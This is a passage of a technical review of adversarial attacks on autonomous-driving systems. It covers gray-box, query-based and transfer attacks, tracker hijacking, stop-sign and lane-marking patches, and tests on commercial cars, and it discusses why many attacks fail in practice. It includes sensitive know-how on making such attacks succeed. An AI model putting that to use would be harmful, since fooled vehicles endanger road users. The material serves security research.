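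AFM's main advantage over PGD is that its changes are harder to see. On SimLingo's daytime frames, PGD succeeded somewhat more often, but AFM's images were much closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.96 against PGD's 0.80. Passengers never see an image altered between the camera and the model, so how visible the changes are matters only if someone reviews the recordings or a filter checks for tampering. Zeng and colleagues expect filters to catch the cruder attacks but didn't test any.

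They also suggest printing AFM's perturbations as patches for billboards or traffic lights, which would remove the time limit. But AFM makes faint changes across a whole frame and fits them to that frame, so a printed patch would need a different search. They have not yet tested the attack physically.

### How much the attacker has to know

Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that gray-box attackers cannot see the model's weights, but in practice AFM needs the weights of the target's own backbone, except in the transfer tests. That access fits the broad NIST range because φ stays hidden, but it does not fit the examples in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*.

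Whether an attacker could get the backbone without the rest of the model depends on the agent. SimLingo's image encoder, InternViT, is a published model, so an attacker could download the original and hope that training on driving data hadn't changed it much. TransFuser's Transformer layers, which combine camera and LiDAR features, were trained as part of the agent, so an attacker who has their weights almost certainly has the planner's weights too and could run an ordinary white-box attack.

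No one has tested AFM with a downloaded encoder in place of the target's own. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) evaluates attacks on 352 classifiers trained on top of 21 public backbones. Its "backbone attack" needs only the public backbone and uses PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and altered images. The paper reports that this attack came close to white-box performance and clearly beat a query-based attack.

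Arakelyan and colleagues' comparison with query-based attacks is weak because they allowed only 10 queries per image, while their own review puts the usual need at 1,000 to 100,000. Their result on retraining matters more for driving. Attacks computed on complete surrogate classifiers worked well if the target's developers had trained only the last layers, but much less well if they had retrained the whole network. Arakelyan and colleagues say the backbone attack remained effective in both cases. However, a driving agent changes more than a classifier does, since it has to learn a new task as well as new images.

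### Freezing and leaving the road

Zeng and colleagues also attacked SimLingo in closed loop, on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. The agent drives from camera images alone, according to *SimLingo* (2025), so it had no second sensor to check an altered frame against. They attacked one frame in ten, and average route completion fell from 100% to 17.3%.

| Attack | Route completion | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes with a large deviation | Routes where the car got stuck |
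|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 10% | 70% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 20% | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 0% | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 20% | 50% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 20% | 60% |

An agent that plans waypoints can fail in two ways. If the attacked waypoints bunch up in front of the car, the controller computes a low speed and brakes, and the agent freezes. If the waypoints keep their spacing but bend to one side, the car leaves its lane at full speed. NCF caused freezing, since the car never moved on any route. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with AFM's "active hijacking".

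The contrast is less sharp in the table. Under AFM the car got stuck on six of the ten routes, and both FGSM and PGD caused more collisions. A car can also get stuck because it has left the road and hit something, so the last column doesn't separate frozen agents from crashed ones. "Hijacking" is also too strong a word, because AFM's loss rewards any change in the features and doesn't let the attacker choose where the car goes.

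The off-road rate of 40.06% can't be a count out of ten routes, so it is probably an average share of the driving. Bench2Drive routes are about 150 metres long, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). If the rate refers to the distance driven, AFM's car covered about 26 metres and FGSM's covered 63, and each drove roughly 10 metres off the road.

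Standard scores would hide the difference between the two kinds of failure. Bench2Drive's driving score also depends on route completion (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026), so NCF would score zero and look like the strongest attack. The benchmark's comfort metric is more misleading, because a frozen agent would seem to offer a comfortable ride. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that across eight models the metric had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car stood still.

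The ten routes are a small and probably easy subset of the benchmark's 220. SimLingo normally fails on more than a quarter of the routes, yet without an attack it finished all ten with no collisions. The attack schedule is also puzzling, because if nine frames in ten were clean, the car should at least have crept forward under NCF. Zeng and colleagues call the schedule a "temporal persistence strategy", which may mean that each altered image stayed in place until the next one and the attack therefore covered the whole drive.

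### A surrogate's gradient as a first guess

The second approach doesn't require any part of the target. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, start from a search much like NES, which estimates the target's gradient from random directions. Their method, P-RGF, tilts each direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

> uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · ξᵢ

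Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, ξᵢ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v, and λ sets how closely each query direction follows v. The attacker measures the slope of the target's loss along q query directions and combines the results as in NES.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker can estimate α from a few queries. One query along v, the direction of the surrogate's gradient, gives the slope in that direction. If the slope is negative, the attacker reverses v. Ten queries along random directions give the approximate length of the target's gradient, and dividing the slope by that length gives an estimate of α.

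Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for λ, and its extremes are the most informative part. The attacker should follow the surrogate and skip the q queries altogether if

> α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (d + 2q − 2)

For an image of 150,528 values and 50 queries, the surrogate gradient is good enough to use alone when its cosine with the true gradient is above 0.026. The threshold is so low because 50 random directions give an estimate with a cosine of only about 0.018. Below the threshold, mixing the surrogate gradient with random directions helps only a little. With α = 0.01, the formula sets λ to about 0.011, and the cosine of the estimate rises from 0.018 to 0.019. Most of the reduction in queries therefore seems to come from steps that use the surrogate alone. In the experiments, those steps came mainly at the start of an attack, because the surrogate and true gradients became less aligned as the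 perturbation grew.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The average number of queries fell from 1,309 to 745 against Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 against VGG-16 and from 673 to 265 against ResNet-50. The saving was largest, at 61%, for ResNet-50, the network most like the surrogate. The saving also depends on how λ is chosen. With λ fixed at 0.5, the attack on Inception-v3 still took 1,119 queries.

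### Searching among learned patterns

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, object that a gradient describes the surrogate only near one image and can mislead. Their method, TREMBA, uses the surrogate to learn which patterns tend to do harm. An encoder turns the image into a short code z, and a decoder turns the code into a perturbation:

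> δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh keeps every value within the budget ε. The attacker first trains both networks so that δ fools the surrogate, then runs NES against the target, changing z instead of the pixels.

In one version, z has 512 numbers. By the formula √(n/d), 20 random directions give a cosine of about 0.2 in that space, compared with 0.012 in the pixel space of a full image. However, the search can reach only perturbations that the decoder can produce. A small space also isn't enough by itself. AutoZOOM searches a compressed space too, but its autoencoder learned only to reproduce images, and the attack needed about 40,000 queries and succeeded on fewer than a third of the images.

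The table gives the average number of queries needed to make four classifiers label a photograph as a tench, a kind of fish. Failed attacks count as 50,000 queries in the averages.

| Target | NES | NES started from a transferred perturbation | P-RGF | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 12,283 | 6,854 | 6,951 | 853 |
| ResNet-34 | 14,418 | 8,737 | 10,221 | 1,206 |
| DenseNet-121 | 12,538 | 8,627 | 11,563 | 1,124 |
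| MobileNetV2 | 10,276 | 9,375 | 14,596 | 1,210 |

TREMBA needed between a fourteenth and an eighth as many queries as NES. When any wrong label would do, it needed only 61 to 183 queries. It averaged 8 queries against Google's Cloud Vision service, which suggests that the first pattern often worked with hardly any search, but that test used only ten images. The attacker must train the networks beforehand. Huang and Zhang used 49,000 images for this, and each target label needs its own pair of networks.

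These results are dated, since the targets were image classifiers from the 2010s, and researchers have since found other ways to combine surrogates with queries. BASES, described in *RobustBlack* (2024), uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) proposes guiding the search with the surrogate's whole loss function instead of its gradient at one point. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), many such methods still depend on a surrogate that transfers well or on extra training.

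### Whether the savings carry over to driving

No published study appears to have repeated these measurements on a driving agent. Zeng and colleagues' review of attacks on such agents lists query-based and transfer attacks but no combination of the two. Yan and Yin list TREMBA only as a general attack method.

A surrogate might reduce the number of queries needed to attack a driving agent, even if its images transfer poorly. PGD images made on SimLingo kept only about 5% of their effect on TransFuser, so SimLingo is a poor surrogate for a pure transfer attack. But if that 5% roughly reflects the cosine between the two gradients, SimLingo's gradient is still as useful as about 380 random directions on an image of 150,528 values. A steering value or a planned path also gives the attacker a continuous loss to measure. TREMBA might be harder to adapt, because the attacker would have to train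 a new pair of networks for each wrong manoeuvre.

Even 265 queries would take 5.3 seconds at 20 milliseconds each, so the reduction in queries would mainly help an attacker who prepares a patch beforehand on a copy of the agent.

In driving research, the transfer test in *Beyond Crash* comes closest to combining transfer with queries. The attacker treats the car's drift from the intended route as the response to a query. Because there are only five precomputed patches to choose from, the attacker can use that response while the car is still driving.

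## From a misled model to a misdriven car

A tracker, a second sensor, rules about the route and a controller may sit between a network's output and the wheels. The car's mass and the grip of its tyres then determine how far a wrong command moves it. Each of these can shrink or enlarge an error.

### Tracking over several frames

In a modular agent, a tracker links detections across frames into a path for each object, so the agent doesn't plan directly from what its detector finds in one frame. As Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, the tracker starts a new track only after H consecutive detections and deletes a track only after R consecutive misses. At 30 frames per second, they use H = 6 and R = 60.

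To make a tracked stop sign disappear, an attacker therefore has to hide it for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. If the attack succeeds on each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 60 successes in a row is p⁶⁰, which is 30% for p = 0.98 and 0.2% for p = 0.9. Real detector misses come in clusters, so the true chance is probably higher, but an attack with a high single-frame success rate can still fail to remove the track.

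Tracking can also prolong an error. The tracker uses a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where it will appear next. In Jia and colleagues' "tracker hijacking" attack, a patch removes the detector's box around a car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track, and the filter estimates that the car is moving sideways. The false track can last for 60 frames after the attack ends, while the real car stays missing until the detector has found it six times. On 20 recorded clips, attacking three frames worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

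Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, got much weaker results from that older attack, which succeeded in at most 25% of their tests. Their own version also searches for the best place on the vehicle to put the patch, and it succeeded at least 90% of the time on the same detectors. They then fed the hijacked tracks into Apollo in a simulator. The car crashed or made a needless emergency stop in 81% of 160 runs, and never did so without the attack. The attacker had access to the detector's weights but not the tracker's settings.

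### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detection would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a simulator, they deleted detections to match the measured rates and let the rest of the pipeline, which consisted of a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, openpilot's speed controller and a standard steering controller, drive the car.

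The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5% to 71% when tested on the detector alone. None caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per speed. The tracker was always already tracking the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could still stop, which at 30 mph is about 15 metres from the sign. One attack with an average success rate of 53% hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

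The 71% also overstates the attack's effect, because it counts every frame in which the detector, YOLOv2, missed the sign, and YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. By the same count, the clean sign would score 66%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the patches are optimised. Earlier attacks showed the patch to the detector at all sizes equally often. But for a car approaching at constant speed v, with η frames per second and a camera of focal length f, a sign of width L appears at size s in a number of frames proportional to

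> η · f · L / (v · s²)

A sign therefore appears near a given size in four times as many frames as near twice that size, and the new patches follow this distribution. The second change restricts the search to distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find the sign and the last point at which the car can still stop. The table gives the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign.

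| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Relevant distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

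With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of 72%, although the 10% result needed an extra loss term. The averages leave out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for a clean sign.

The original attacks failed completely partly because of the settings. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. With the tracker settings from Autoware, which delete a track after five misses, the rate was 50% if the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and zero if it braked at 6 m/s². The stopping distance, v²/2a, probably explains this. From 35 mph, the car needs 36 metres to stop with the gentler braking and 20 metres with the harder braking. At 36 metres the sign is small in the image and easy to hide.

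The finding also doesn't extend to every object. An older attack using a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt already led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues cite the stop-sign result as a central reason for testing attacks on moving cars.

### A second sensor, inside or outside the network

Sensor fusion can compensate for an error in one sensor if a second sensor contradicts it and the agent gives the second enough weight. Sahu and colleagues continuously blurred TransFuser's camera images but left its LiDAR untouched, and its driving score still fell almost to zero. The network may never have learned to fall back on LiDAR, since its training images were not blurred. Ma and colleagues note that attackers can also target several sensors at once, and that earlier work has fooled fused perception through the camera alone.

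Emergency braking offers better protection when it has its own sensor. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran openpilot in a simulator and inserted errors directly into its network's output, with sizes taken from earlier patch studies. Every attacked run without safeguards ended in an accident. When the error made the car ahead seem farther away, emergency braking prevented all the accidents if it had its own sensor, but only 19% if it relied on the network's false distance. These runs begin with a misled model, so they don't show how often a real patch would mislead it.

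Steering errors were harder to correct. Safeguards that included a simulated driver and independent emergency braking prevented only 53% of the accidents, partly because the driver took 2.5 seconds to react. With a reaction time of one second, the driver alone prevented 78%.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues falsified both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with emergency braking prevented only 50% to 52%. They attribute the drop to the braking system, which had priority over the driver. But those runs also included a check that blocks extreme commands, and the check is the more likely cause, because the driver with the check and no emergency braking prevented only 38%.

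### Route points, controllers and the road

Many CARLA agents receive target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compares TransFuser trained with these points to TransFuser trained with only coarse commands such as "turn right". The version with commands completed 56% of its routes on average and strayed from the route 0.86 times per kilometre. The version with target points completed 84% and never strayed. When Jaeger and colleagues forced agents that use target points out of their lane, the agents steered towards the nearest point, which brought them back to the centre.

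This habit could undo a steering error caused by an attack at every target point, even in an agent with no explicit rule about the route. It can also enlarge an error if the next point lies beyond a bend, because the agent may head straight for the point and cut across the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues observed this in both TCP and TransFuser without any attack.

The standard Bench2Drive controller, as *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes it, brakes if the car is going more than 10% faster than the waypoints imply, so an attack can trigger braking by pulling the waypoints a tenth closer together. But the controller cuts the throttle above 5 m/s (18 km/h), so spreading the waypoints apart can't make the car accelerate beyond that speed.

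For steering, the controller stores the last 40 errors, which cover two seconds at 20 frames per second. A false direction in one frame has little effect on the accumulated error, though the rate-of-change term briefly strengthens the response. The controller in *Learning by Cheating* (2019) also fits an arc through all the waypoints before it steers, which averages out errors in individual waypoints.

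The car's inertia also limits the effect of brief errors. If a false command accelerates the car sideways at 2 m/s², the car moves 2.5 millimetres in 0.05 seconds but a metre in one second (½at²). A slippery road makes recovery harder. In Chen, Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the safeguards prevented 47% of steering accidents at the original road friction, but only 18% when friction was cut by 75%.

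### Patches against three Leaderboard agents

Wong and colleagues tested how much these later stages matter by attacking complete CARLA Leaderboard agents without changing their code. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, all drive from camera images without LiDAR. TCP and NEAT also receive GPS target points, while Rails has none and predicts its commands directly.

They worked at two places in one simulated town, a straight road and a right turn. For each patch, they recorded several drives past the place and inserted the patch into the images. They then optimised its colours with AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The patches were coarse, at most 18 pixels wide. A stopping attack used one patch of 4 square metres, and a steering attack used two of 6 square metres each.

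The stopping patches, placed on the straight road, made all three agents stop and fail to complete their routes. TCP drove past a patch of random noise, and past one optimised without corrections for colour and lighting, so the stop depended on the computed pattern. Three repeats with TCP gave the same result.

Wong and colleagues tried steering attacks only on TCP and NEAT. The patches were meant to send the car left into the oncoming lane on the straight road, and to make it accelerate straight ahead at the turn. At first every attempt failed, even though the patches changed the direction of the predicted waypoints. On the straight road, for example, TCP's waypoints turned left but its steering command did not. The agents' rules had replaced the waypoints' direction with the direction of the next GPS target.

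When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the same patches made it leave its lane. NEAT still took the turn correctly with its rules off, and they credit its PID controller. But when they replaced NEAT's predicted direction with a constant left turn, the car left its lane despite the controller. The controller therefore doesn't block wrong directions in general, and the patch's effect was more likely too weak or too brief to misdirect the car.

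With the rules on, even the constant left turn couldn't push either agent out of its lane, so a steering patch had little chance at the two test sites from the start. Wong and colleagues calculate from the Leaderboard's routes that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the town. Such an attack might work at the remaining locations, up to 70% of the total, but they tested none of these. They also didn't try to steer Rails, which has no GPS target to fall back on.

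Making the car stop is probably easier than making it turn. A rule that compares directions has nothing to correct when the waypoints collapse towards the car. TCP also combines two predictions, one from waypoints and one from direct commands. According to Wu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the Leaderboard version takes the higher of the two brake values but averages the steering on straight roads. One misled prediction can therefore stop the car, but averaging weakens its effect on steering. Once the car has stopped, the patch also stays in view from the same angle, whereas a steering patch has to keep working as the view changes.

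### Why blurred cameras did more damage

The attackers in Sahu and colleagues' study couldn't query the target, yet their attacks did far more damage than Wong and colleagues' steering patches. When the blur covered every frame, TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. TransFuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. InterFuser spent 45% of its driving outside its lane and got stuck after 9% of the route.

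Wong and colleagues placed one or two patches at a chosen spot to cause a particular manoeuvre, while Sahu and colleagues disturbed the images from all the cameras along a whole route in dense traffic and counted any infraction. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), targeted attacks require deeper knowledge of the system than untargeted ones, because the wrong prediction has to lead to one specific failure.

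The studies mostly agree on steering. In 33 of Sahu and colleagues' 36 attacked runs, the car's average distance from the lane centre stayed below 0.4 metres. TransFuser and InterFuser both receive GPS targets, which may have kept them in their lanes, as they did with TCP and NEAT. Most of the damage came from collisions and running red lights, and GPS targets give no information about either.

The driving score also magnifies the difference because its penalties multiply. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) cites the argument behind Bench2Drive that long routes mix different kinds of failure. It adds that an agent can outscore a more careful one by pushing past an obstacle instead of stopping. A low score therefore doesn't show which part of the agent failed.

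Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's safety controller for its smaller drop in driving score. Averaged over all 18 attacks, InterFuser's score fell from 74 to 57, while TransFuser's fell from 100 to 35. But the controller relies on a map of nearby objects that the network predicts partly from the attacked images, whereas TCP's rules rely on GPS, which the patches couldn't alter. Its dependence on those images may be why InterFuser's controller helped against mild disturbances but failed under continuous blur, much as emergency braking failed when it relied on a false distance.

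The finer comparisons between attacks are unreliable because the tables give only one result per setting. One attack adds a faint pattern that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there. With a budget of 4, it cut TransFuser's score to 23 when applied to every frame, but to 1 when applied to every fourth frame. Attacking fewer frames shouldn't do more damage, so the difference probably came from chance encounters with traffic. Sahu and colleagues also didn't test random noise of the same size, so it's unclear from these runs how much of the damage was due to the computed pattern.

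### Attacking the whole agent

A white-box attack's high success rate on the model alone can overstate the danger, because the gradient usually stops at the network's output. The stop-sign redesign recovered much of the lost effect by adding only the car's stopping distance and a cautious guess about the tracker's settings. Wong and colleagues suggest studying attackers who know an agent's code or configuration. Such an attacker might look for errors too small to trigger the rules, though Wong and colleagues haven't tested this. A steady error of 2° moves a car about a metre sideways over 30 metres, but the next camera image would give the agent a chance to correct it.

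A query-based attacker can account for the later stages without knowing how they work by scoring what the car does instead of what the network predicts. Boloor and colleagues' search for painted lines did this, but each query required a whole simulated drive. Querying only the network is faster, but the search may find a perturbation whose effect the rules or the controller cancel.

Transfer attacks face a second mismatch because the target's rules and controller may differ from the surrogate's as much as its network does. Zeng and colleagues' transfer tests end at the planned path, so they don't measure how much more effectiveness an attack loses from this mismatch. Shared designs can help the attacker. For example, *ControlLoc* worked against four different trackers without access to their internals.

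An attacker who watches the car can also make up for part of the loss. The patch-switching attack in *Beyond Crash* worked on most routes, even against TCP, whose rules had defeated Wong and colleagues' fixed patches. The attacker's repeated corrections may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different versions of TCP and different routes.

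## Attacks on physical vehicles and production systems

A printed pattern reaches a car's network only after a printer, the light and a camera have altered it. In the notation of expectation over transformation, where A places the patch p in the scene x under viewing conditions t, the network receives

> C( A(x, P(p), t) )

Here P is the printer's effect on the colours and C is the camera's processing of the image. In a simulator, the attacker can know all of these. On a road, the attacker has to guess t. The maker of a commercial car also keeps C and the network secret, and can change both with an update.

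### What distance, light and the camera do to a pattern

An attack's strength can change greatly within a few metres. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested printed versions of three published stop-sign attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, outdoors on the detectors they were designed for. FTE's average success rate against YOLOv5 was 47.5%, but it hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres, 3% between 15 and 20 metres, and 75% between 25 and 30 metres.

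The attack itself contributes little to RP2's average of 57% against YOLOv2, because the detector misses even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, between 10 and 15 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one (76% of frames against 71%).

Wang, Luo and colleagues also criticise earlier tests in which the camera moved straight towards the sign. A real sign stands beside the road, so an approaching car sees it from an increasingly oblique angle. Light is harder to control, and Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so their results don't cover dusk, rain or headlights. Kong and colleagues' printed sign caused nearly as large a steering error as their digital one, but the two errors were measured in different scenes, so comparing them doesn't show how much printing weakened the attack.

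Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how software in a Tesla Model S compressed the wide brightness range of its camera images before passing them to its neural networks. This compression may weaken or strengthen a faint adversarial pattern. Tesla had already replaced the compression routine once in the software versions the lab examined, so a pattern that survived the old routine might not have survived the new one.

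### Earlier tests on production systems

Researchers have tried white-box, query-based and transfer attacks on production driving software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

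Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, attacked the lane detector of a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. They analysed the car's software until they could read the detector's input image and its output image of detected lanes. This let them add markings to the camera image digitally and search for one that was faint to people but that the detector would register as a lane line. This offline attack was query-based because it used the detector's outputs and no gradients.

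Each candidate marking had only eight parameters, which kept the search small. Particle swarm optimisation worked best of the five search methods. It moves many candidates towards the best solutions found so far.

Jing and colleagues then put stickers on a road to create a false line and let the car steer itself across a junction. At about 40 km/h, it followed the line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. They describe one drive and give no success rate.

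They also calculate that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. A car that starts out driving straight would need a steady sideways acceleration of 12 m/s² to move 5.1 metres across in that time. Ordinary tyres can't provide that much, so the driver probably had longer. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour, replied that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

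Tencent Keen Security Lab had also remotely taken over the Autopilot computer in the same car model and steered the car with a gamepad. The lane attack did not require hacking into the victim's car.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) used full access to openpilot, including its weights, to design road patches that looked like dirty repairs. The car limited how fast the steering could change, so one misled frame could move it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The patch therefore had to mislead many frames in a row, and the car's position in each frame depended on the earlier errors. They predicted these positions with a model of the car's motion and warped recorded images to match. Because the steering calculation had no usable gradient, they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane lines rather than to change the steering directly.

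In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patches caused the car to leave its lane at least 97.5% of the time, on average within about 0.9 seconds. In a simulator, every attacked car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck. In a real car, the researchers fed the attack's recorded effect into the software, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten runs despite automatic emergency braking. Those runs show how the wrong steering affects a car, but not whether a printed patch would fool its camera.

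Both targets have since changed. By version 0.9.7, openpilot used an end-to-end design that planned the car's path directly from camera images, according to Chen, Xiao and colleagues. This design is also vulnerable, at least to digital attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* added patches to the car ahead in recorded videos, which made openpilot's network misjudge the distance to it. One attack caused an average error of about 30 metres at the closest range and under 7 metres farther away.

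In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot used cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The company has since moved to cameras alone, and in 2024 it switched its Full Self-Driving software to an end-to-end network. The old result is therefore poor evidence of how that network would respond to the same stickers.

### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

At the 2025 NDSS security symposium, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the first large-scale test of published sign attacks on commercial cars. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the makers, they don't reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car.

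Wang, Xie and colleagues tested pure transfer attacks. They computed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed them. All the patterns were meant to hide a sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one, which they call C2, recognised both. They tested six patterns on each of these five pairings of car and sign, for a total of 30 combinations.

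Only two of the 30 attacks worked, and both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. None of the six patterns hid the speed-limit sign from C2. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 52%. FTE had the highest reported rate, 90%, and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail every run in 5% of cases. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, so they are very unlikely to all have high success rates.

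The study also defined success narrowly, as the car's display not showing a sign when it should have. It didn't test whether a car would run a stop sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

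### How a car's memory of signs changes the odds

In every test, three of the four cars (C2 and the two that recognised only speed limits) kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. An ordinary object tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

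With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while a false sign has to fool the detector only once. Divide the approach into m windows, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in window i. If the windows are independent, the chances of success are

> hiding a sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ
>
> showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

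An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time in each of five windows succeeds overall 33% of the time, while a false sign that fools the detector 20% of the time in each window succeeds overall 67% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this model to recalculate the results of their printed stop-sign attacks on public detectors. With full access to the detectors, RP2's success rate fell from 57% to 7%, SIB's from 87% to 45% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5%. The average for transferred attacks fell from 39% to 13%. SIB's false signs, by contrast, succeeded 88% of the time with full access and 64% after transfer. The team didn't try false signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate on those cars applies only to the harder kind of attack.

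They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars. Results from the two cars that recognise stop signs give this explanation little support, because C2, the only car that an attack fooled, had the memory and the other did not. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered more in that comparison.

The test speed may also have favoured the cars. They drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park where the tests took place. If memorising a sign takes one second, a car covering 30 metres has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. By the formula above, an attack with an 80% success rate per window would hide the sign 5% of the time at 5 mph and 61% of the time at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failures might therefore have been successes at normal speed.

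### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer physical studies have used production cameras and test vehicles. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran four public object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them repeatedly dropped below 40%, and in one frame it was 3%. These drops occurred mainly in the dark.

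Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the makers' own detectors might respond differently. Their test used no optimised pattern, so it was not a white-box, query-based or transfer-based attack. It shows that a production camera can pass on a disturbance strong enough to mislead a detector.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested physical attacks on a vehicle that maps the road from its sensor data as it drives. The experiments, some of which used a flashlight, took place on closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the vehicle, a second held a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment. Such precautions help explain why few tests use full-size vehicles.

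The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can distort a system's estimate of an obstacle's distance, which could trigger an unexpected manoeuvre or a collision. A search of papers and news from 2025 and 2026 found no published test of a computed pattern against a working robotaxi.

The main tests compare as follows.

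| Test | What the attacker had | Family | Result on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | No access to the car's model | Transfer | Altered signs fooled a commercial system |
| Jing and colleagues | A car of the same model, with readable inputs and outputs | Query-based, offline | Car steered into the oncoming lane |
| Sato and colleagues | openpilot's code and weights | White-box | Injected attack effects caused ten collisions in ten runs |
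| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Two public detectors | Transfer | 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign |

### Interference on public roads

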